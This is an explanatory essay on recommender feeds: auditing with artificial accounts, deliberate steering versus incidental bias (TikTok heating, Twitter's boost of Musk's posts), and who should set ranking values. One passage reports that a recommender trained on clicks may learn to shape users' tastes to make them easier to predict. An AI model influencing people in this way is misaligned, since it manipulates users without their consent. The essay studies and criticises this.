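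Zhou and colleagues start with 100 accounts, group them by behaviour and merge what each group learned into one account, which leaves 26. After 20 rounds on the film data, these 26 accounts found between 4 and 27 per cent of the target films, depending on the recommender. Twenty-six accounts clicking at random found between 3 and 23 per cent. A hundred random accounts found more than the 26 trained ones on all five recommenders, so intelligent clicking saved effort but did not make up for having fewer accounts.

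Accounts with a strong existing taste could shift the general mix of their recommendations towards a different taste after about nine rounds, but particular items were much harder to reach. After 20 rounds, the trained accounts had found 19.6 per cent of war films, but only 6.8 per cent of the 44 film noir titles and 6.4 per cent of the 471 romances. Even after 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55 per cent of its targets, and none of the methods brought up many obscure items.

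These recommenders are much smaller than a commercial feed, so the percentages will not apply to TikTok or X. But the ceiling matters for any audit that uses artificial accounts, because when a video never appears, the auditor cannot tell from the feed alone whether the platform is suppressing it or the accounts did not behave in a way that would bring it up.

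## Telling deliberate steering from incidental bias

When an audit finds that a feed favours one kind of content, people usually want to know whether the operator intended it. They can't tell from the recommendations alone, because a deliberate weight and an accidental imbalance in the training data can produce the same feed. Suppose two video apps offer only comedies and documentaries, and viewers finish one in five showings of each. Both apps train on finished views with a softmax loss, so they recommend each category in proportion to its weighted finished views. App A's operator wants to promote comedies and gives each finished comedy a weight of 3. App B's operator uses no weights, but its early catalogue contained few documentaries, so its log has three times as many showings of comedies as of documentaries.

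| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings of comedies and documentaries | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,500 and 500 |
| Finished comedies and documentaries | 200 and 200 | 300 and 100 |
| Weight of a finished comedy | 3 | 1 |
| Comedies' share of recommendations | 600 / 800 = 75% | 300 / 400 = 75% |

The apps can become even harder to tell apart. In App A's next 2,000 showings, viewers finish 300 of 1,500 comedies and 100 of 500 documentaries. If the operator now removes the weight and retrains on these showings alone, comedies still get 75 per cent of recommendations. The two apps then have the same code, logged counts and recommendations. Only a record of the earlier weight would show that one operator steered.

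Audits of real feeds have the same problem. X amplified right-leaning posts about as much for left-leaning accounts as for right-leaning ones, and Morosini and colleagues interpret this as a "level effect" that applies to everyone, rather than as personalisation. That narrows the possibilities, but a level effect could come from an operator giving right-leaning posts extra weight, or from a ranker with no such weight if these posts attract more replies from all sides. Bekavac and Mayer warn that outside methods can show how a system behaves, but not why. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier studies of X and looks for causes in X's published code, which can reveal the rule behind a tilt but seldom records why someone chose it.

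### Evidence of an aim

Documents are the best evidence of intent, since they can record why people chose a setting. But companies often have several motives and publish the most flattering one, as Facebook did with its 2018 ranking change. Leaked documents may have been written by people who had no part in the decision.

A weight that applies only to a named author or group is hard to explain as an accident. The lack of such a weight is weak evidence against deliberate steering, because an operator can favour a group through something its members share, such as a language. Names in code can also wrongly suggest steering. For example, X labels posts by political inclination, but Bekavac and Mayer found no sign that this affects ranking.

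A sudden change on a known date can link a tilt to a decision, unless something else changed at the same time. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) reports that contentious accounts got more engagement after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, but it could not separate the effect of the takeover from that of an algorithm that may already have favoured right-wing accounts. Dates are sometimes more useful for ruling out a cause. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found that views of X posts by Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party AfD, began to rise on 16 December 2024. Her public conversation with Musk took place more than three weeks later, so it cannot have started the rise.

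If an effect disappears when engineers reset one setting and retrain the model, the setting caused it. This test doesn't show why anyone chose the setting, and it can miss a cause that has already affected the logged data, as app A's weight did.

A ranking that lowers the metric the operator usually maximises is a reason to suspect deliberate steering. If an app that maximises watch time keeps promoting videos that reduce it, someone may want those videos promoted for another reason. But a system can also lose watch time by mistake, for example by missing some users' tastes, as may have happened before the sleep reminders. Steering can also leave watch time unchanged or even raise it, for example when an operator promotes a partner's videos and they turn out to be popular.

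An operator that learns of a setting's effect and keeps the setting can no longer call the effect an accident. The effect may still be a foreseen side effect rather than the aim, because removing the setting might have done more harm. It also matters whether the people who knew about the effect had the power to change the setting.

The table applies these tests to four familiar cases.

| Case | Most useful evidence | Most likely explanation |
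|---|---|---|
| Duration bias | Long videos raised watch time, which Kuaishou was maximising, and no known weight singled them out | Incidental bias at first; a foreseen side effect wherever an operator measures it and leaves it |
| Angry reaction | All five emoji reactions had equal weight; staff learned of the link to misinformation in 2019, but the weight stayed above zero until autumn 2020 | Deliberate steering toward strong reactions, with misinformation as a foreseen side effect from 2019 |
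| Paid accounts | Twitter's 2023 code multiplied their scores by 2 or 4 | Deliberate steering in 2023; unclear since paid status became a model input |
| Sleep reminders | The bonus applied only to certain clips at certain hours, and use rose against the campaign's purpose | Deliberate steering toward the clips, with an incidental rise in late-night use |

Deliberate steering may not have its intended effect. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts gained exposure in Twitter's ranked feed, found no significant gain for accounts with the paid check mark. The study covers Twitter before it became X, but may not cover the weeks when the published boosts applied.

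### TikTok's heating button

In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could promote videos by hand, which they called "heating". The story relied on internal documents and six current and former employees, according to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*. One of these sources described heating as "boosting videos into the For You feed through operation intervention". An employee entered the number of views a video should get, and the system delivered them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. The company often used heating to attract influencers and brands, offering views in exchange for partnerships.

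Heating is deliberate by almost any test, because someone picks a particular video whether or not the model predicts that people will like it. But that person does not always act for the company. Leow (2023) notes in *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret 'Heating' Button To Make Any Video Viral* that employees also used the button for personal interests. If an employee heats a friend's video against company policy, the employee, not TikTok, is steering the feed. If managers know that employees misuse the button and do not restrict its use, the company has accepted a foreseen side effect.

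TikTok did not deny the practice. A spokesperson said that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002 per cent of videos in users' feeds, according to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven* (2023). Gutelle (2023) welcomed this as a change from the company's earlier "denials and diversions".

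TikTok's figure of 0.002 per cent seems to contradict the internal documents, in which heated videos made up 1 to 2 per cent of the videos people watched each day. Both can be true if TikTok counted different videos and the documents counted views. If 0.002 per cent of videos received 1 to 2 per cent of views, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The figures may also cover different countries or periods, and if both count views, they can't describe the same set of views.

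An outside auditor would probably miss heating. A heated video has many views and probably many likes, so it looks popular. Ibrahim and colleagues used popularity baselines to judge whether TikTok favoured Republican videos, and those baselines would count a heated video's views as public interest. Like the sleep reminders, heated videos could keep affecting recommendations after the promotion ends.

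Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step". eMarketer asked whether heated videos could carry a label like the one on sponsored posts. Such a label would let users and auditors distinguish videos that staff promoted from those the model recommended.

### Elon Musk's posts in February 2023

On 12 February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views, while Musk's had just over 9.1 million when he deleted it.

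Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, describes what followed. Musk flew to the San Francisco area that night to demand answers, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix his engagement. About 80 people worked on the problem. By Monday afternoon, they had exempted Musk's posts from the usual filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed, and they had multiplied his scores by 1,000. A Musk post that the model scored at 0.002 would then outrank another user's post scored at 1. This factor appeared in the code as a "power user multiplier", although it reportedly applied to only one user. After complaints, Twitter lowered the factor but kept a boost.

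The engineers had some reason to suspect a fault. By some internal estimates, Musk's posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. Many people had also blocked or muted him, which might have reduced his reach. Fixing such a fault might have doubled his exposure, and it would not have required exempting him from rules that applied to everyone else.

Musk called the Platformer article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, whom he said Twitter would sue (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said his likes and views over the previous six months, especially relative to his follower count, showed that Twitter had not boosted him above normal levels. He admitted that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who wrote the article, called his statement about their source "completely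 false" and stood by their reporting. Musk had earlier posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". He seemed to be admitting that his posts were everywhere, but the joke is weak evidence of what caused this.

Two studies with outside data support the report. In *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) compared the number of views on Musk's and Biden's posts with their levels in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, the running average for Musk rose to four standard deviations above his earlier level, while Biden's showed no such rise. The share of Musk's viewers who liked a post did not change. Gravino and colleagues conclude that his posts had not become more engaging. An increase in engagement would have been an innocent reason for the algorithm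 to promote them.

The steady rate of likes is slightly puzzling, though, because a multiplier of 1,000 should push posts to people who don't care for them and so lower the rate. Biden's account is also a poor control for the bug Musk described. If it replied less often than Musk's did, equal prominence for replies would have helped Musk more. Accounts that replied as often as his would have made a better comparison.

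Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting their participants' feeds that month. The table shows how often four accounts appeared among the top ten tweets.

| Account | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 |
| President Biden | 206 | 295 |
| CNN | 365 | 119 |
| The New York Times | 529 | 135 |

Musk gained 1,236 appearances, and the next most amplified account gained 144. A ranker trained on engagement would favour a famous and provocative owner to some extent, but it is hard to see why it would favour him by so much. Together with the timing and the internal sources, this makes a deliberate boost the most likely explanation. The outside data cannot confirm the factor of 1,000 or show who ordered the boost. The code Twitter released on 31 March cannot show what ran in mid-February, although Musk presented the release as an act of radical transparency,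 according to Robison (2023).

It is harder to tell whether Twitter deliberately promoted accounts that Musk interacted with. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that an interaction with Musk increased an account's exposure in the ranked feed more than any other factor the study measured, adding about four viewers per 1,000 users. Twitter could have given these accounts extra weight, but Musk's replies also bring attention, and a ranker that predicts engagement would respond to that attention without any special rule.

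### The break in July 2024

On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump for president shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined engagement with posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts from January to late October. They used a statistical method to find when engagement departed from its earlier average, and it identified the day of the endorsement. The table shows the increases after that date.

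| | Views | Retweets | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | +138% | +238% | +186% |
| Other political accounts | +57% | +152% | +130% |

Graham and Andrejevic suspect that the algorithm changed but say that nobody can be sure without inside access. They add that it would be surprising if Musk were not tilting the platform, given what he had done before. His past conduct makes a second boost more plausible, but it doesn't show that one happened in July. X did not answer a request for comment.

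The most obvious alternative explanation is the assassination attempt, which drew huge attention to politics on the same day. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions it. Comparing Musk's account with others removes any increase in interest that they all shared, but not the extra interest in Musk, who had just made news himself.

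The same figures allow a rough version of the test that Gravino and colleagues applied to February 2023. Musk's likes grew faster than his views, so his likes per view rose by about 20 per cent (2.86 / 2.38 = 1.20), compared with about 46 per cent for the other accounts. People were therefore responding more eagerly to political posts in general, as one would expect after such an event. Musk's smaller rise suggests that some of his extra views may have come from people less interested in him, which could be the result of either a boost or sudden fame.

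A second part of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones and found a break on 14 July. The evidence for a partisan boost was weaker, because Republican accounts gained views but *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports no significant partisan difference in retweets or other engagement. The groups also differed in more than party, since the Democratic accounts belonged to politicians and the Republican ones to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. X's public code was no use for settling the question, as the company had not updated it since July 2023. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher, told Iyer it was hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

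The evidence for a boost is thus much weaker than in February 2023, when insiders described a specific change and no assassination attempt happened at the same time. X could settle the question by releasing its record of ranking changes for the week of the attempt.

### Does intention matter?

Even with a complete record, people would still disagree about how much the operator's aim matters. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without their permission. On this view, an operator that changes people's tastes by mistake has not manipulated them, and has perhaps done something less serious. The distinction has practical consequences because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*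 notes, people commonly think that manipulation undermines consent.

A traditional way to separate aims from side effects is to ask whether the plan would have failed without the effect. Heating a video would have failed if the video got no extra views, so the views were an aim. Facebook's weight on the angry reaction would have served its purpose just as well without spreading misinformation, so that spread was a side effect.

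This test gives a doubtful result for an experiment that Sunstein uses in *Manipulation* to introduce the problem of definition. In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could affect their emotions. Some saw fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative ones. The experiment would have succeeded as research even if nobody's mood had changed, so by the traditional test Facebook did not aim to make anyone sadder, even though it changed the feeds to find out whether it could.

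Other definitions of intention would cover this case. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews one that Ashton adapted from criminal law for AI systems. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Applied to companies, the definition would mean that an operator intends the duration bias if it knows its labels favour long videos, could use other labels, and profits from the extra watch time, even if it has no interest in long videos as such.

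A recommender can also learn to influence people without being instructed to. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence users if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, a system trained to maximise clicks over many sessions gains by making a user's tastes easier to predict. It may never act on this incentive because it lacks the data or capacity. If it does, Ashton and Franklin point out, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in a convenient way. For the operator, such influence is incidental bias, however systematic it is. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are still responsible for it.

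### Foresight and negligence

Critics of the intention view focus on the person affected. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions, because manipulation depends on whether an injustice explains their behaviour. If a badly chosen weight causes a user to see more misinformation, the user is no better off than if someone had intended it.

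If only aims count, an operator can also avoid responsibility by not checking for bias. The company whose player fails on older phones would not be responsible as long as it never compared label rates between languages. If negligence counts too, its responsibility depends on whether it should have checked. Carroll and colleagues cite a middle position from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not intend to manipulate, only pursue some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. That description fits an operator that maximises watch time and ignores repeated warnings about the effects.

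Laws differ on whether manipulation requires intent. In US financial markets it does, while in Britain it does not. Most American laws against deceptive trade do not require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as important evidence. Intent is especially hard to prove when an algorithm made the choice. Regulators could instead look at a firm's "performative power", its ability to change how people behave, which *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* discusses in connection with recommenders. They would then not have to establish the firm's motives. A platform with more performative power would have more reason to test its labels before using them.

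Corrections pose a problem for the view that foreseen effects carry the same responsibility as intended ones. Engineers who replace watch time with watch-time gain know that makers of long videos will lose exposure. On this view, they are as responsible for that loss as if they had intended it. Almost any change to a ranking has predictable losers, so the view needs a further standard, such as whether the operator had a good reason and no less harmful alternative. Facebook eventually removed the weight on angry reactions without losing activity, which makes its earlier delay look worse, but it learned this only by trying the change.

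The sleep reminders are easier to judge on this view. Nobody appears to have foreseen that they would increase late-night use, and the platform kept a control group, so it is hard to call the platform negligent. If it repeated the campaign unchanged after seeing Luo and colleagues' results, it could no longer claim that the effect was unforeseen.

### No neutral label

A more radical objection is that "bias" and "steering" both imply that the operator has departed from a neutral feed, and no such feed exists. Carroll and colleagues ask what having no recommender would mean. It could mean random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all. As with amplification, the result depends on which of these is the baseline.

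The chronological feed, the usual baseline, also favors some accounts over others. In a study by Milli and colleagues, it showed participants far more posts from The New York Times and CNN than Twitter's ranked feed did. The researchers think this is because news outlets post more often than ordinary accounts, and a chronological feed favors frequent posting. One could therefore describe Twitter's ranking either as suppressing the news or as correcting an advantage for frequent posters.

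Ashton and Franklin reject random recommendations as a baseline too. They would instead ask users about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a gossip channel and wish they didn't, or dislike lectures and want to like them more. If a recommender taught this person to enjoy lectures, the change would be welcome. Measuring the change cannot show that it was welcome, so the operator has to ask. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people also care how a change comes about, and may accept learning but not subliminal influence. Asking about meta-preferences gives users a say that a fixed baseline does not. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change the meta-preferences as well, and the user's approval would then be partly a result of the recommender's influence.

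Some researchers avoid these problems by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that a system that orders maths exercises exists to change what students believe. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) presents another hard case for this view, a simulation in which learning programs choose routes through a small road network. Each journey takes 2 units of time if all the programs take a shortcut, but only 1.5 if they split evenly between the two other routes. The recommender steers them toward the split by choosing the signals they see while they learn. The programs are not people, but drivers in their place would all arrive sooner. Calling this manipulation may be accurate, but it does not show that anything is wrong with it.

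The claim that every ranking is steering leaves out a reason to object more to the "power user multiplier" than to the choice of watch time as a label. By Platformer's account, Twitter had a rule for ranking everyone's posts and made an exception for its owner, whose scores it multiplied by 1,000. TikTok's heating likewise put hand-picked videos into a feed that many users took to be a guess at their own interests. In both cases, the operator's normal rule can serve as the baseline, so the objection doesn't require a neutral feed.

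That baseline reveals only departures from an operator's own rule, not whether the rule is fair. An operator that announces a boost for paying accounts and applies it consistently has followed its rule, so anyone who objects to the boost has to object to the rule itself.

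## Who may decide the values

Whether an operator intended to favor some content doesn't settle whether it may keep doing so. Deliberate steering can be acceptable, as when a news site gives local reporting extra weight and tells its readers, while unintended bias can do harm, as duration bias did to the makers of short videos.

In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three things about anyone who governs others: what they use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Lazar finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it has no authority to govern because Facebook alone decided to create it. In his view, the people subject to the power must grant that authority through democratic procedures.

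This standard would be far too strict for a recipe site. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar accepts looser standards when little is at stake. Promoting or demoting one post usually matters little, but a large platform makes so many of these choices that together they can decisively affect public debate. The same label may therefore need more justification on Facebook than on a hobby site.

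### The operator decides and says so

Somebody has to choose a label before a recommender can learn. One argument for letting the operator choose is that it knows the system and can be held responsible for it. Publishers have always made such choices. Swedish Radio's editors rate clips for public-service value, and a newsroom could use NAILS to set a target mix for its whole site. If publishers could promote only what readers had already chosen, editors could not decide that a famine matters more than a celebrity's divorce. Readers who disagree can go elsewhere if they know what the publisher is doing.

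Lazar compares authorising someone to use power with consenting to an act. Consent is doubtful if people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to withdraw it. Facebook's 2018 announcement fell short because it told users about "meaningful interactions" but not that a comment could be worth 30 likes. TikTok's users could not have agreed to heating before they knew it existed. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which builds on Lazar's three questions, lists four requirements of fair procedure: notice, a chance to comment, consistency and a way to contest decisions.

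The main objection is that people can be told about a rule without agreeing to it. They can leave a news site more easily than a network their friends or customers use. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) adds that users have little agency in algorithmic recommendation. They choose which accounts to follow, but the platform picks other posts for them based on questionable assumptions, for example that someone who watched one video for a certain number of seconds will appreciate another. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people accept the rule.

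### Users decide for themselves

If users set the aims of their own feeds, nobody has to accept someone else's idea of what they should watch. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited version of this that Meta has built. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "reality TV". The system checks each one against the user's history and displays a selection. The user can remove an interest or type in a new one, such as painting, and these edits override anything the model infers later. For a new interest, the system looks for matching videos, temporarily raises their ranking scores and can reserve a few of the top places for them.

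In a review of 7,261 displayed interests, 393 users rated about 88.5 per cent as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given in 41 per cent of rejections, was that the user had watched such content without being interested in it. These users could correct a mistake that a system relying on watch time would have kept repeating.

On Instagram, the average user received a matching video on the same day for 79.6 per cent of newly declared interests. Only part of this was due to the control. In a randomised test, switching off all the special steps lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so perhaps close to half of new interests would have received a matching video anyway, though the two figures define success slightly differently. Receiving a single matching video is also a weak measure of success.

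Removing a topic is harder. Guo and colleagues tested an extra step that demotes videos similar to those a user has asked not to see. It reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8 per cent on the same day and by 24.0 per cent at 28 days, compared with the normal filter alone. They report only these relative changes, not the underlying rates. If 50 out of 100 suppressed topics came back at 28 days with the normal filter, 38 would still come back with the extra step.

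Users liked 11.55 per cent of the videos that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.90 per cent of other recommendations. But they spent 10 per cent less time on the matching videos and more often skipped them within three seconds. The comparison was not randomised, but it shows how much the assessment of a user control can depend on whether the operator uses likes or watch time as the label for success.

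Meta's "Your Algorithm" control lets people adjust their recommendations. It started on Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and reached Instagram's Feed and Explore pages in June 2026, according to *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). Facebook followed on 13 October. Facebook users can add or remove topics or type a request to a chatbot, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. In its announcement, which Sunil quotes, Meta says people can now "interact directly with the algorithms that rank and recommend what you see".

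### What topic controls leave out

Meta's description is too generous. CLEAR gives users an editable list of interests but keeps the existing rankers, and Guo and colleagues say it does not expose the system's whole internal state. Facebook uses several models together, and their inputs change frequently, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Someone who adds "local politics" will probably see more of it, but cannot decide whether a calm report on the council's budget should rank above a furious argument about it. If the value model gives comments a high weight, the argument may rank higher.

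Users also can't tell Facebook to stop counting long viewing time as a success. Meta's *User Control* groups the company's controls under content, interaction with other accounts, and time management, none of which covers labels or weights. The value sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested on X let users set the weights, but a language model still supplies the labels.

The main objection to letting users control their own feeds is that feeds affect other people, and even complete control would not answer it. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, selecting the tweets that users wanted did not reduce hostility towards their political opponents. The operator must also choose settings for users who never choose their own.

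### Those affected decide together

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users, creators and others affected by a recommender should help design it. At present, designers set the goals and choose the measures, and users mostly take part as test subjects. The paper distinguishes "power to" do something within a system from "power over" the conditions under which people use it. Your Algorithm gives people the power to change their topics. Participatory design, which began in Scandinavian labour movements, would also share power over the data, the training objective and the decision to launch.

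They describe four levels of participation. The table applies these to the choice of a label for the invented short-video app.

| Level | How the app chooses its label |
|---|---|
| Consultation | The company asks viewers for their opinions, then decides |
| Involvement | Viewers and creators discuss draft labels and can influence the company's decision |
| Participation | They guide the work and can raise new questions, such as whether to use watch time at all |
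| Co-production | They have an equal say in the label and in whether the trained model is good enough to launch |

The best argument for sharing these decisions is that engineers have no special authority on what is good for society, and that other people know things engineers miss. In interviews for an earlier project, teachers who searched for factual texts for their pupils complained that search engines often led them to paywalls. A system trained on clicks would count a click on a paywalled article as a success, but a teacher helping to define the label would probably object.

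Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge serious difficulties. Participants may want incompatible things, and even experienced designers find some metrics hard to interpret. A company can hold one workshop and present the result as a shared decision, a practice that critics call "participation-washing". Companies that depend on engagement may not want to give up power, and no manageable group can represent the users of a global platform. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small systems. Their paper sets out a programme but does not test whether shared decisions produce better recommenders.

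### Choosing measures for medieval charters

Monasterium.net, a website for historians, is an example of sharing part of the decision. It hosts more than 685,000 documents and is the largest online collection of medieval charters. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025) describes five one-hour group discussions held in March 2025 to find out what the site's recommender should aim for. Each group had five experts. The groups represented archivists and librarians, organisations that supply or digitise material, the platform's own staff, researchers and students, and publishers.

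The participants all valued relevance, but popularity met strong resistance. One participant from the publishers' group asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another said that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might raise interesting research questions. But one member of the platform group thought popularity could help newcomers. Participants also disagreed about whether every collection should be equally visible or the best documents should come first.

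The researchers turned the discussions into eight proposed measures, two for each stage of a historian's work.

| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether a series of recommendations forms a coherent path; how recommendations are spread across archives, periods and types of document |
| Interaction | Fit with the user's changing task and expertise; whether user controls improve the results |
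| Integration | Relevance, adjusted for the quality of the catalogue data; help in finding connections between documents |
| Impact | Whether recommended documents appear in published research; balance between the groups' priorities |

These are only directions, and working out the formulas will reopen some of the arguments. The measure of spread, for example, compares recommendations with the make-up of the collection. If one archive supplied 90 per cent of the charters and another 10 per cent, recommendations in proportion to the collection would give the smaller archive a tenth of the exposure, while equal visibility would give it half. Using the collection as the reference therefore favours one side of a dispute that the participants had not settled.

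The researchers wrote the measures after the discussions, so the study is closer to involvement than to co-production. Its task was also easier than it would be on a social network, because the participants were experts with connections to the site. The owner of a commercial platform could ignore the participants. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, suggest borrowing from theories of deliberative democracy and stakeholder governance, which take such differences in power into account.

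### The law sets limits

Legislators answer to people who never use a platform but live with its effects, and a law binds companies that would not share power voluntarily. *Democracy Needs Reach* argues that governments may constrain how platforms design recommenders when doing so serves important democratic goals, even if it hurts the platforms' business. Letting legislators decide also comes closest to meeting Lazar's requirement that authority come from the community through democratic procedures.

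The main objection is that governments have interests of their own. A minister who could set the ranking weight for political posts would have a reason to demote criticism. Legislation is also too slow for details such as X's weight for "not interested", which changed four times in about four months. The disclosure and opt-out rules in the EU's Digital Services Act mostly avoid both problems because they don't specify which posts should come first, so the operator keeps a lot of discretion.

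These approaches can be combined. Law can guarantee disclosure and the ability to opt out, and users can overrule the operator on matters of taste. Shared decisions make most sense for labels and weights whose effects reach well beyond the person using the feed.

### Nudging toward health or sustainability

Recommenders that promote healthy food or greener travel are a useful test because many people support these goals. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two randomised studies in which 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A language model explained each recommendation in one of four ways: by mentioning only the person's preferences, adding plain facts about sustainability, framing those facts to make them more persuasive, or appealing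 to what other people do.

The plain facts left choices essentially unchanged, although people rated these explanations more highly than those without them. Framing raised the share of sustainable choices to 69 per cent, and the appeal to other people's behaviour to 67 per cent.

Halimeh and colleagues say that the nudges preserve autonomy because they change only the text and not the options. This is partly right, since nobody lost access to a hotel. But the facts alone did not change what people chose, so the effect came from the wording. None of the four versions tested telling travellers that the site had worded its explanation to influence their choice, which is different from telling them about a hotel's emissions. The argument is also weaker for a recommender that gives greener hotels extra weight in training, because travellers can't see a sample weight and disagree with it as they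 can with a sentence, or consider a hotel that never appears.

Disclosing the aim is probably enough when the stakes are low, the information is true, and people can easily find the other options or turn the nudge off. An online shop that says "We list lower-emission coffees first" beside a button for sorting by price meets these conditions.

Health nudges mainly affect the person who receives them, so that person's considered preferences should usually override the operator's aim. If a recipe app openly promotes low-calorie meals and a user recovering from an eating disorder asks it to stop, the app should comply, however many other users benefit. A nurse who works nights should also be able to turn off sleep reminders. If someone asks for reminders in the afternoon and dismisses one at 3 a.m., the earlier request is better evidence of their considered preference. An app can record such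 a request and follow it until the user changes it, as CLEAR does with declared interests.

Sustainability is different because other people suffer much of the harm from a polluting choice. A traveller's wish not to hear about emissions is a good reason to let them turn the messages off, but it does not settle how the site should rank hotels by default. An operator may reasonably list greener hotels first if it tells users. Legislators should decide whether the harm is serious enough to justify removing hotels from the list altogether, because they also answer to people who never book a room.
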